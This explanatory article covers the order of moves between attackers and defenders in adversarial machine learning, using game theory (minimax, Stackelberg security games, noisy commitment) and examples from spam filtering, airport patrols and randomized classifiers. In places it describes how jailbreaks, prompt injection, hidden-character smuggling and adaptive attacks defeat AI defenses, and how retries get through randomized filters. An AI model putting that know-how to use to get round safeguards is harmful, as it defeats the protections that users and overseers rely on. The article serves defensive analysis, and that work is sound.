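# Who moves last: the order of moves between attackers and defenders, and the robustness claims it supports

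## The game between defender and attacker

Spammers earn money when their messages get past a spam filter. A spammer can open an account with the email provider that runs the filter, send a draft there, and reword it until it reaches the inbox. The provider can then collect the messages that got through and retrain the filter on them, after which the spammer can start testing again. It is not obvious who moves last in this exchange, but the filter's value depends on it. A filter that stops 99 percent of last month's spam may stop very little of next week's if spammers test their drafts against it as they write.

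The same goes for any AI system that somebody has a reason to defeat, whether it checks faces at a gate, refuses to explain how to make a weapon, or reads a person's email and acts on it. Developers add defenses to these systems, measure how well the defenses hold, and sometimes use the measurements in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Each measurement depends on assumptions about the order of moves, including whether the attacker could study the defense before choosing an attack and whether the defender could respond in time.

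Attackers can act very quickly on what they know. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes phishers who use invisible characters to break up the words that email filters look for. The trick is better known as a way to slip hidden instructions to AI models. Messages matching Microsoft's search pattern for it rose from about 21,000 on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (The News International, 2026).

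### Players, moves and aims

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the contest as a game in which the defender and the attacker each have a set of possible actions and a loss to minimize. The defender, who builds or runs the system, chooses a model along with any filters and monitors around it. The attacker chooses an input, such as an email, an image or a typed request. Defenders want few errors, but they also need the system to stay useful, so a spam filter can't simply block all mail. Some attackers are content with any mistake, while others need a particular one. An intruder at a face-recognition gate, for example, has to be mistaken for someone with access. Goodfellow therefore warned against assuming that every such game is minimax, meaning that one side's loss is exactly the other side's gain.

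An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Goodfellow coined the term while helping Christian Szegedy and colleagues write a 2013 paper, which showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Goodfellow now prefers this broad definition, which also covers inputs that aren't slightly altered versions of existing ones, such as spam written from scratch.

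Language models brought two further kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose wishes the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, so that the model does something like leak the user's data or send an email the user never asked for. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

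### Threat models and access

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency's official taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by similar criteria, adding the type of system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because nobody has said which attacks count.

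The attacker's knowledge is the part that bears most directly on the order of moves. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box access, one in which the attacker sees the model's scores for every possible answer and one in which the attacker sees only the final answer. Many levels of access fall between white-box and black-box, and Goodfellow complained that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access.

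Keeping the model private gives the defender limited protection. An attacker with no access to it can build other models, find inputs that fool them, and try those inputs on the real target. Goodfellow reproduced results from Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four classifiers at once cut the accuracy of a fifth, which was not used to build them, to between 0 and 6 percent. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that information about the target model helps attackers most, but that attackers without it can do almost as well if they know enough about the training data or process.

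Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret, like an encryption key, provided that the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. They argue for white-box testing because a defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

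Researchers disagree about whether the threat model should include the attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise argues that robustness has not increased if an attack that took one second now takes ten. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) would instead include computation in the threat model because real attackers have to pay for it. The answer probably depends on the attacker. A tenfold rise in cost could ruin a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but it would hardly trouble someone who needs to succeed only once.

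Knowledge of a defense matters only if the attacker uses it. A static attack is fixed before the defense exists or chosen without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defense. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks with large budgets against 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

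### The adversarial risk formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender's problem in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname{E}_{x,y}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and *f*_θ the model they define. The loss ℓ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds to the input whichever change δ from an allowed set *S* makes the loss largest. The symbol E denotes the average of this largest loss over labeled inputs drawn from the normal data distribution. This average is the adversarial risk, and the defender looks for the θ that minimizes it.

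The attacker's maximum is nested inside the defender's minimum, which sets the order of play. The attacker knows θ before choosing δ, and chooses δ separately for each input. The defender chooses θ once and cannot respond to the attack. In the terms from economics used in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017), the defender is the leader, the attacker is the follower, and best play by both gives a Stackelberg equilibrium.

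For example, suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly, but some allowed change would fool it on five of those nine. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each correct label as 0, the ordinary risk is 0.1 and the adversarial risk is 0.6. The robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right under attack, is 40 percent. If the tester's attack finds a damaging change for only two of the five images, the tester will measure an adversarial risk of 0.3 and report a robust accuracy of 70 percent.

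An attack gives only a lower bound on a model's adversarial risk. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A low measured risk can mean either that few damaging inputs exist or that the attack was bad at finding them. Calculating the true risk is intractable for most models of interest. A robustness certificate, where available, avoids the search for damaging inputs by proving that no allowed change alters the output.

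The formula also depends on what the defender assumed about *S*. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount, and trained a model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that kept more than 89 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, noted that nobody had yet broken that defense under its own rules, then allowed any alteration that left the digit readable. When they changed only the background pixels, robust accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, in a median of six tries and with no knowledge of how it worked. This does not refute the original claim, which concerned small changes to pixels, but it shows how little that claim covers. Gilmer and colleagues could find no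 real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible; someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over.

The formula averages over random inputs that the attacker can alter, so it also leaves out the attacker's choice of input. A spammer, for example, chooses what to send and can send it a million times. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack" in which the attacker alters nothing and tries ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds that the attacker can then repeat that input at every encounter, so even a model with a 1 percent error rate fails every time once the attacker has found such an input.

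### Who goes first

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state the rules of their games, and one of their questions was "Who goes first and is the game repeated?" They observed that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker goes first. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model will produce inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, or distribution. The defender can collect samples and train a new model to handle them, or a detector to flag them. Even an ingenious procedure keeps drawing from the same distribution, and machine learning is good at learning distributions from samples.

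Goodfellow's example is the text CAPTCHA, the warped lettering that websites once used to keep out automated visitors. The roles are reversed, because the website is trying to fool a neural network. The website has to publish its puzzles first, and anyone who wants to get past them can collect as many as they like and train a model on them. Machine learning systems had beaten text CAPTCHAs by 2013.

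The argument fails once the attacker's procedure takes the defender's model as an input. Suppose a defender trains a detector on a thousand captured attacks, and it catches nearly all further attacks of that type. An attacker who can study or query the detector now searches for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. These inputs come from a distribution that did not exist until the defender built the detector. Retraining on them produces a new model and, with it, a new distribution of attacks, so the defender never has a fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues point out that researchers had already gone through this cycle with methods for detecting adversarial examples, many of which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke in 2017, and suggest that clearer rules might have helped them avoid it.

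*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes an early game model of spam filtering with the same structure, published by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. The defender starts by assuming the data is clean, and the adversary responds with the best attack on the resulting filter. The defender then responds with the best filter against that attack, and so on, so each new filter is built to counter the previous attack rather than the next one.

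A defense against current attacks can still be good enough if the defender updates it faster than attackers adapt. Gilmer and colleagues borrow a distinction between reactive defenders, who can keep up in this way, and proactive defenders, who can't and so have to anticipate attacks they have not seen. They praise a spam filter that D. Sculley and colleagues designed to cope with deliberately misspelled words, because spammers were misspelling words at the time. The filter could still make mistakes in the worst case, and years later nobody had a perfect one, but it was a sensible move in a repeated game. The formula of Mądry and colleagues describes a single round, so it doesn't account for the value of such a move.

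### Three meanings of "moves last"

The term "moving last" conflates three things that do not always occur together: acting later in time, having seen what the other side chose, and still being free to change one's own choice.

The order of moves depends less on timing than on what each player knows about the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns, one of which settles its plan months before the other. If neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the game is still simultaneous. Similarly, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page in January, and a company might release an assistant that reads the page in March. If the attacker knew nothing of the assistant and the company knew nothing of the page, neither has the advantage of a second mover.

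What each side has seen matters, and models of spam make different assumptions about it. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter. According to *Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection* (2020), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek objected in 2005 that a spammer has to reverse engineer the filter, and they asked how efficiently that can be done. In a 2012 model described in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), each side chooses without knowing the other's move. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), the filter comes first and the spammer observes it while writing. This last assumption seems the most realistic for a provider whose filter anyone with an email account can test, though, as Lowd and Meek pointed out, observing the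 filter takes work.

Seeing the other side's choice is useful only while the choice stands. A commitment is a choice that the other side can rely on not changing before it acts. In the classic story, as told by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cortez burned his ships on landing in Mexico and made sure the Aztecs saw it. With retreat impossible, both armies could plan on his staying to fight. Cortez wanted to be bound, but a defender usually does not, because an attacker can study a fixed defense for as long as it likes. If a spammer tests a draft in the morning and the provider retrains the filter at noon, the afternoon's mailing meets a filter the spammer has never tried. A developer who has published a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot change the copies people already have.

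Being able to change a choice also helps only if the change comes in time. A provider that blocks a phishing message on Tuesday doesn't protect people who typed in their passwords on Monday. For a claim about robustness, a side moves last if it chooses knowing the other side's choice and the other side cannot reply before the harm occurs or somebody prevents it. A spammer who has checked a draft against the current filter therefore moves last on the first mailing, and the provider moves last on every copy that arrives after it has updated the filter to block the message.

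## How the order of moves changes the outcome

How much a player gains by moving last depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is always the other side's gain, moving last never hurts. If their interests partly overlap, a player may do better by moving first and letting the other side see the move. Both results change when players randomize their moves.

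### Moving last in a zero-sum game

Write *u*(*d*, *a*) for the defender's payoff when the defender chooses *d* and the attacker chooses *a*, so that the attacker's payoff is −*u*(*d*, *a*). A defender who moves first expects the attacker to pick whichever attack makes *u* smallest, and so chooses the defense with the largest minimum. A defender who moves last sees the attack and picks the best defense against it, so the attacker chooses the attack with the smallest maximum. The first of these payoffs is never larger than the second:

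$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\; u(d,a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\max_{d}\; u(d,a)$$

To prove this, take any defense *d*′ and any attack *a*′. The worst result for *d*′ is no better than its result against *a*′, which in turn is no better than the best result any defense gets against *a*′:

$$\min_{a}\; u(d',a)\;\le\; u(d',a')\;\le\;\max_{d}\; u(d,a')$$

Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the *d*′ that makes the left side largest and the *a*′ that makes the right side smallest, which gives the inequality. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the attacker never loses by moving last either. For a zero-sum contest, then, the adversarial risk formula assumes the order less favorable to the defender. (Its minimum and maximum are the other way around because it measures loss rather than payoff.)

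The two sides of the inequality are equal if one defense is the best reply to every attack, because the defender then loses nothing by announcing it first. The order matters when the best defense depends on the attack.

Suppose an email provider can run one of two filters and a spammer can send one of two types of message. Filter A stops only type 1, and filter B stops only type 2. The provider's payoff is the share of spam it stops. If the provider installs filter A and the spammer knows it, the spammer sends type 2 and all the spam gets through. Filter B fails in the same way, so a provider that moves first with a pure strategy stops nothing. If the spammer chooses first and the provider sees the choice, the provider installs the matching filter and stops all the spam.

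Suppose the provider picks a filter at random for each message, using filter A with probability *p*. It then stops a type 1 message with probability *p* and a type 2 message with probability 1 − *p*. A spammer who knows *p* sends the type more likely to get through. At *p* = 0.7, the spammer sends type 2 and the provider stops only 30 percent of the spam. The provider does best at *p* = 0.5, where it stops half of the spam whichever type arrives. The spammer can also randomize by sending the two types equally often, which gets half of the messages through even if the provider knows the proportions and moves last. When both sides randomize this way, the provider stops half of the spam regardless of the order of play.

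Randomizing works only if the second mover sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A spammer who knew which filter would check each message would always send the type it misses, and the provider would again stop nothing.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many pure strategies. If *p* and *q* are the players' mixed strategies and E is the average over their random draws, then

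$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\; \operatorname{E}[u]\;=\;\min_{q}\,\max_{p}\; \operatorname{E}[u]$$

This is the minimax theorem. It also determines the outcome when the players choose simultaneously. The usual prediction then is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could gain by changing only their own. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the Nash and Stackelberg solutions of a finite zero-sum game give the same answer.

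The theorem's conditions may not hold for a defender. Each player must be able to use any mixture of strategies and keep the draws hidden, but a company that puts one fixed model online has chosen a pure strategy. The players must also care only about the average payoff. Blocking half of all spam halves the spammer's income, but an attacker who needs only one success in ten independent tries, each blocked half the time, will fail just 1 time in 1,024. The payoffs in that game are different, so the provider would have to work out its best mixture again.

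Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't supply the mixture. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) point out that problems with one optimization nested inside another rarely have an exact formula for their solution, and that even very simple ones can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves them efficiently in general. Their method therefore searches for good defenses through small improvements, following the slope of the defender's payoff while recalculating the attacker's reply.

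### When moving first helps

Outside zero-sum games, the follower's best reply may also be good for the leader. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the row player chooses *a* or *b* and the column player chooses *c* or *d*. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays *c* | Column plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

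The row player gets 1 more from *a* than from *b* whatever the column player does, so *a* dominates *b*. If the two choose simultaneously, the row player will play *a*, the column player will expect that and play *c*, and each will get 1. The pair (*a*, *c*) is the only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the row player can commit to *b* before the column player chooses. The column player then plays *d*, because it yields 1 and *c* yields 0. The row player gets 2, twice the Nash payoff, even though *b* is worse for the row player than *a* in every column. Committing to a 50/50 mixture of *a* and *b* gives the column player an expected 0.5 from either column, and raises the row player's average to 2.5 if the column player chooses *d*.

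The row player gains only if the commitment is binding. Once the column player has chosen *d*, the row player would prefer to switch to *a* and get 3. A column player who thought this possible would play *c*, and both players would again get 1.

The figure of 2.5 also depends on how the column player breaks a tie. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, which makes the outcome a "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption makes little difference to the payoff here. If the row player raises the probability of *b* to 51 percent, the column player gets 0.51 from *d* and 0.49 from *c*, so it chooses *d*, and the row player still averages 2.49. A leader can usually break ties with a small adjustment like this. Without the assumption, however, there would be no best commitment, because any probability above 50 percent could be improved by moving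 it closer to 50.

A leader who can randomize never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the leader can commit to their strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium reply is still a best reply to that strategy. If the follower has several best replies, then under the tie-breaking rule they choose one that is at least as good for the leader as the equilibrium reply. The leader may also find a better commitment, as the row player did.

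Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, worked out the general result, including for games where ties remain. A follower's unresolved ties can leave the leader with a range of possible payoffs, so they compare payoffs as sets. In that sense, leading is at least as good as any Nash equilibrium or correlated equilibrium (in which players coordinate by following signals from a common source). Their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), adds that the range is a single payoff in generic games, whose payoffs contain no coincidental ties.

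Defenders have reason to be careful about assuming that an attacker with several equally good replies will choose the one that does the least damage. Naveiro and Ríos Insua call this the optimistic position and contrast it with a pessimistic one, in which the defender plans for whichever of the attacker's best replies does the most damage. The pessimistic position is a safer basis for a security claim, especially if the defender has only estimated what the attacker wants.

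The guarantee also fails for a leader who cannot randomize. In the two-filter game, a provider that commits to one filter stops no attacks, while a provider in the Nash equilibrium stops half of them.

### Guards, targets and security games

Computer scientists have used these results to schedule guards. In a security game, the defender has a limited number of resources, such as patrols, to protect a larger number of targets, and the attacker chooses one target. The coverage of a target is the probability that a resource is protecting it. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the attack meets a guard and one for each if it doesn't. If the attacker chooses target *i*, which has coverage *c*ᵢ, the defender's expected payoff is

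$$c_i\,U_d^{c}(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_d^{u}(i)$$

where the superscripts *c* and *u* stand for covered and uncovered. A guard must always help the defender and hurt the attacker, but the two amounts need not match. An attacker who gives up on a well-guarded, sensitive site and goes to an unguarded one that the defender values little may leave both players better off, so the game isn't zero-sum.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker gets 3 from either of the first two targets if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. The third target is worth 2 unguarded and 0 guarded. The defender loses 1 from any successful attack and nothing from a failed one. The defender's best plan is to guard each of the first two targets half of the time and never guard the third. Every target is then worth 2 to the attacker. If the guard spent some time at the third target,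 at least one of the first two would be worth more than 2, and the attacker would go there.

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on such a game. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how the program randomizes the placement of checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. The police can adjust or override its schedules when local conditions require it. The US Federal Air Marshals Service uses a similar program, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to commercial flights. Scheduling marshals is harder because each one has to fly a tour that returns to its starting point and fits the marshal's location and hours.

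Both programs treat the defender as a leader whose schedule the attacker studies before acting. The attacker needs to know only how often the dogs visit each terminal, not which one they will visit today. Korzhyk and colleagues cite evidence that terrorists plan attacks with some sophistication and take much of their information from public sources. They also observe that a follower who has watched the patrols can choose a target without knowing what the defender values, whereas an attacker in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game has to work that out. The defender, however, needs to know the attacker's payoffs, and in practice has to estimate them.

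The deployments show that police forces could turn a mixed strategy into a working timetable. They are much weaker evidence that the timetable deters attackers, because attacks on airports are too rare for a useful before-and-after comparison.

### If the attacker isn't watching

Some attackers act without first watching the defender, perhaps because surveillance is costly or the guards are undercover. The defender then faces a simultaneous game and might need a different strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues found a condition under which the defender doesn't have to know which game it is in. They call a set of targets that one resource can cover together a schedule, and the condition is that every subset of a schedule is also a schedule. For example, a guard who can protect two sites on one round must also be able to protect only one of them. When this condition holds and the attacker strikes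 a single target, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy.

The proof starts from the fact that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. Suppose some Stackelberg strategy didn't minimize it, so that the attacker's favorite targets were worth more than the minimum. The defender could take a strategy that does minimize it and reduce coverage on those same targets until each was worth very slightly more to the attacker than any target outside that group. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but each would have more coverage than under the original strategy. The defender would be better off, so the original strategy could not have been the best commitment. The argument needs the condition on subsets because the defender has to remove coverage from some targets without removing it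 from others.

The Los Angeles problem satisfies the condition, since each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time. The air marshals' problem doesn't, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as a civilian, but would have to commit to doing nothing if that flight were hijacked, and the hijackers would have to believe it.

Another example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. The defender has one guard, who can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 and 4. The defender would much rather see an attack on target 1, worth 10 to the defender if guarded and 9 if unguarded, than on target 2, worth −2 if guarded and −3 if unguarded. The attacker gets 2 from target 1 if it is guarded and 5 if it is unguarded, and 3 from target 2 if it is guarded and 4 if it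 is unguarded.

In simultaneous play, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody will attack, so the guard always covers targets 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the attacker can observe the defender, the defender does better by sending the guard to targets 3 and 4 half of the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie in favor of target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. But if the attacker isn't watching and goes to target 2 as before, the defender gets −2.5, because the guard is away half of the time.

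An attacker who can strike several targets at once can also make the two solutions differ, even if every guard covers just one target. Suppose a defender has one guard for three sites, and the attacker can strike two of them at once. An attack on site 1 does 11 in damage if the site is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, so a guard there is useful almost entirely as a deterrent. An attack on site 2 or 3 does 3 in damage if the site is unguarded and none if it is guarded. The attacker prefers site 1 if nobody guards it, but a visible guard there two-thirds of the time is enough to send both attacks to the other sites, and the defender loses 5 on average. In a simultaneous game, the attacker can't see the guard and so isn't deterred. The defender therefore never guards site 1, the attacker always hits it, and the average loss is 12.5.

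To see how often the two solutions differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in all but a few games, generally fewer than 6 percent, and in every game once there were enough different schedules. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it often wasn't a Nash strategy, across a wide range of settings. The air marshals have many schedules, mostly pairs of flights, so their Stackelberg strategy is probably also a Nash strategy as long as there is only one attack. However, the games used random payoffs rather than payoffs based on real threats, and a coordinated attack on several flights is plausible.

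A defender may also be unsure whether the attacker will observe its strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues model this by letting the attacker observe the defender's mixed strategy with some probability and otherwise choose without seeing it. A strategy that is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. If no strategy is both, the defender's best strategy may be neither, and they leave computing it in large games for later work.

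### Commitments observed with error

An attacker who has to learn about a defense by testing it, as spammers do, will get some of it wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight error in what the second player sees of the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example, in which each player chooses S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

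| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets more from C than from S whichever move the follower makes, so when they move simultaneously, both choose C and the leader gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's move before choosing, the leader commits to S, the follower does best by matching it, and the leader gets 5.

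Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it treats a "C" signal as an error and plays S anyway. The leader can then switch to C without changing the follower's move and get 6, so playing S for certain is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies has both players choosing C, as if the follower had seen no signal.

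Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. If the leader sometimes plays C, the follower has reason to take a "C" signal seriously. Turocy's version has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. A "C" signal is then equally likely to be true or an error, which leaves the follower indifferent. The follower always plays S after an "S" signal and about 49 percent of the time after a "C" signal, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader's average payoff is about 4.99, and it approaches the full 5 as the error rate falls to zero. An equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

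Bagwell knew about the mixed equilibria of the example, so the dispute is mainly over which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that one theory for choosing among equilibria selects the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended part of the reply to games with more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They showed that, unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, at least one of the outcomes that sequential reasoning predicts without noise survives when the noise is small. By contrast, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) studied in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* where players end up if they learn by trial and error or if successful strategies spread through a population. Under almost all the processes they studied, play could settle on the equilibrium with no advantage for the leader,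 and often only there.

People in a laboratory learned to commit. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. When signals were wrong 1 percent of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg move in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10 percent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction fits the first round with 10 percent errors fairly well, but it doesn't fit how players behaved once they had experience. Oddly, commitment was less common by the end when there was no noise, which Huck and Müller attributed mostly to boredom.

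The cost of observing the leader can matter as much as the accuracy of the observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small amount to observe the leader, both players get the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. The advantage of commitment returns if players sometimes make mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds that commitment can keep its full value in a contest where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

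These difficulties arise because the leader would prefer a different move if nobody could see it. A defender whose Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy has no reason to switch, because that strategy is already a best reply to an attacker who hasn't seen it. How well attackers observe the defender therefore matters less for the airport police than for Bagwell's leader or for defenders who guard a site mainly to scare attackers away.

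Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the defender of a computer system plans for a well-informed attacker. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, model a defender who keeps switching a system between configurations. They assume that a stealthy and persistent attacker will learn the defender's switching probabilities by probing, so the defender might as well announce them at the start. The attacker also learns each past configuration and is uncertain only about the current one. They call this a worst case for the defender, and it seems a reasonable one for any service that attackers can test for months with little effort.

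### The leader's advantage and the attacker's second move

Game theorists describe a leader's advantage, while Nasr and colleagues titled their paper on broken defenses *The Attacker Moves Second* as a warning. The two views are compatible because they compare moving first with different alternatives. Von Stengel and Zamir compare it with moving simultaneously, and they let the leader randomize. The warning compares it with seeing the attack and then responding, and it usually concerns one definite defense. The payoffs from the two-filter game and from Korzhyk and colleagues' two-by-two game show both comparisons.

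| When the player moves | Provider, two-filter game | Row player, two-by-two game |
|---|---|---|
| First, with a pure strategy | 0 | 2 |
| First, with a mixed strategy | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simultaneously | 0.5 | 1 |
| Last, against a pure strategy | 1 | 1 |
| Last, against a mixed strategy | 0.5 | 1 |

The provider gains nothing by moving first, even with the best mixture, and loses everything if it moves first with one fixed filter. The row player, by contrast, gains from moving first with either a mixture or a single fixed move. It would get only 1 by moving last, because *a* is its best reply to both columns and the column player, anticipating *a*, would choose *c*.

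A leader benefits from showing its move when the follower's response also suits the leader. An email provider with a visibly good filter may persuade spammers to target another provider's customers, and a visible guard may divert an attack to a site where it does less harm. But someone determined to get a particular secret out of a particular AI system can't switch to another target, and succeeds only if the developer fails. Such a contest is close to zero-sum, so letting the attacker study the defense can't help the developer, and it can do the developer great harm if the defense is a single fixed model.

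## Randomized and secret defenses

A defender who has to move first can still hide part of the move. In the two-filter game, a provider that picks a filter at random stops half of the spam on average, as long as the spammer can't see which one it picked. But many attackers can try again, and some can work out the secret.

### Retries

If the provider makes a fresh 50/50 draw for each message, an attacker who needs one success almost always gets it within ten tries. A defense that independently stops each try with probability *b* lets at least one of *N* tries through with probability 1 − *b*ᴺ. Even at *b* = 0.99, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

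The provider could instead pick one filter at random and keep using it. Resending a blocked message then fails, because the same filter blocks it again. But the block also reveals which filter is running, so an attacker who switches to the other type of message gets through on the second try. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting at least one message through.

| Attacker | Fresh draw for each message | One secret draw, kept |
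|---|---|---|
| One try, knowing only the odds | 50% | 50% |
| Ten tries with the same message | 99.9% | 50% |
| Two tries, switching type after a block | 75% | 100% |
| One try, having seen the draw | 100% | 100% |

If the provider picks a filter at random for each message, what the attacker learns about one filter doesn't help with the next, but the attacker can resend the same message until it gets through. If the provider picks one filter at random and keeps it, resending doesn't help, but the attacker can learn about the filter from its answers. The provider could also choose the filter using a secret key and the text of the message, so that identical messages always get the same answer, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing a word. Limiting the number of tries helps in most of these cases, but only if the provider can tell that the tries come from the same attacker.

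### What a mixture can gain

A classifier can randomize too. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the inputs are points on a line. Half of the data lies at 0 and is labeled negative. The other half is labeled positive and is split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels a point positive only if it is below −1/2, and the other only if it is above 1/2. The attacker can make either classifier, used alone, get every point wrong by moving the negative points into its positive region and the positive points to 0.

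Picking one of the two classifiers at random for each input lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to 3/4. A positive point at 0 still fools both classifiers, but the attacker has to move a negative point either left or right, which fools only one. If the attacker always moved negative points to the right, a defender who knew this could always use the left-hand classifier and reduce the risk to 1/2. If the attacker chooses left or right at random, the defender has no pattern to exploit and the risk stays at 3/4. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy.

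Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, studied a more general game with two labels. The defender can choose any classifier that takes the sign of a continuous score, and either label can occur anywhere in the input space. The attacker can move each input by up to a fixed distance, but is penalized for either the number of inputs it moves or how far it moves them. The attacker doesn't randomize. Pinot and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

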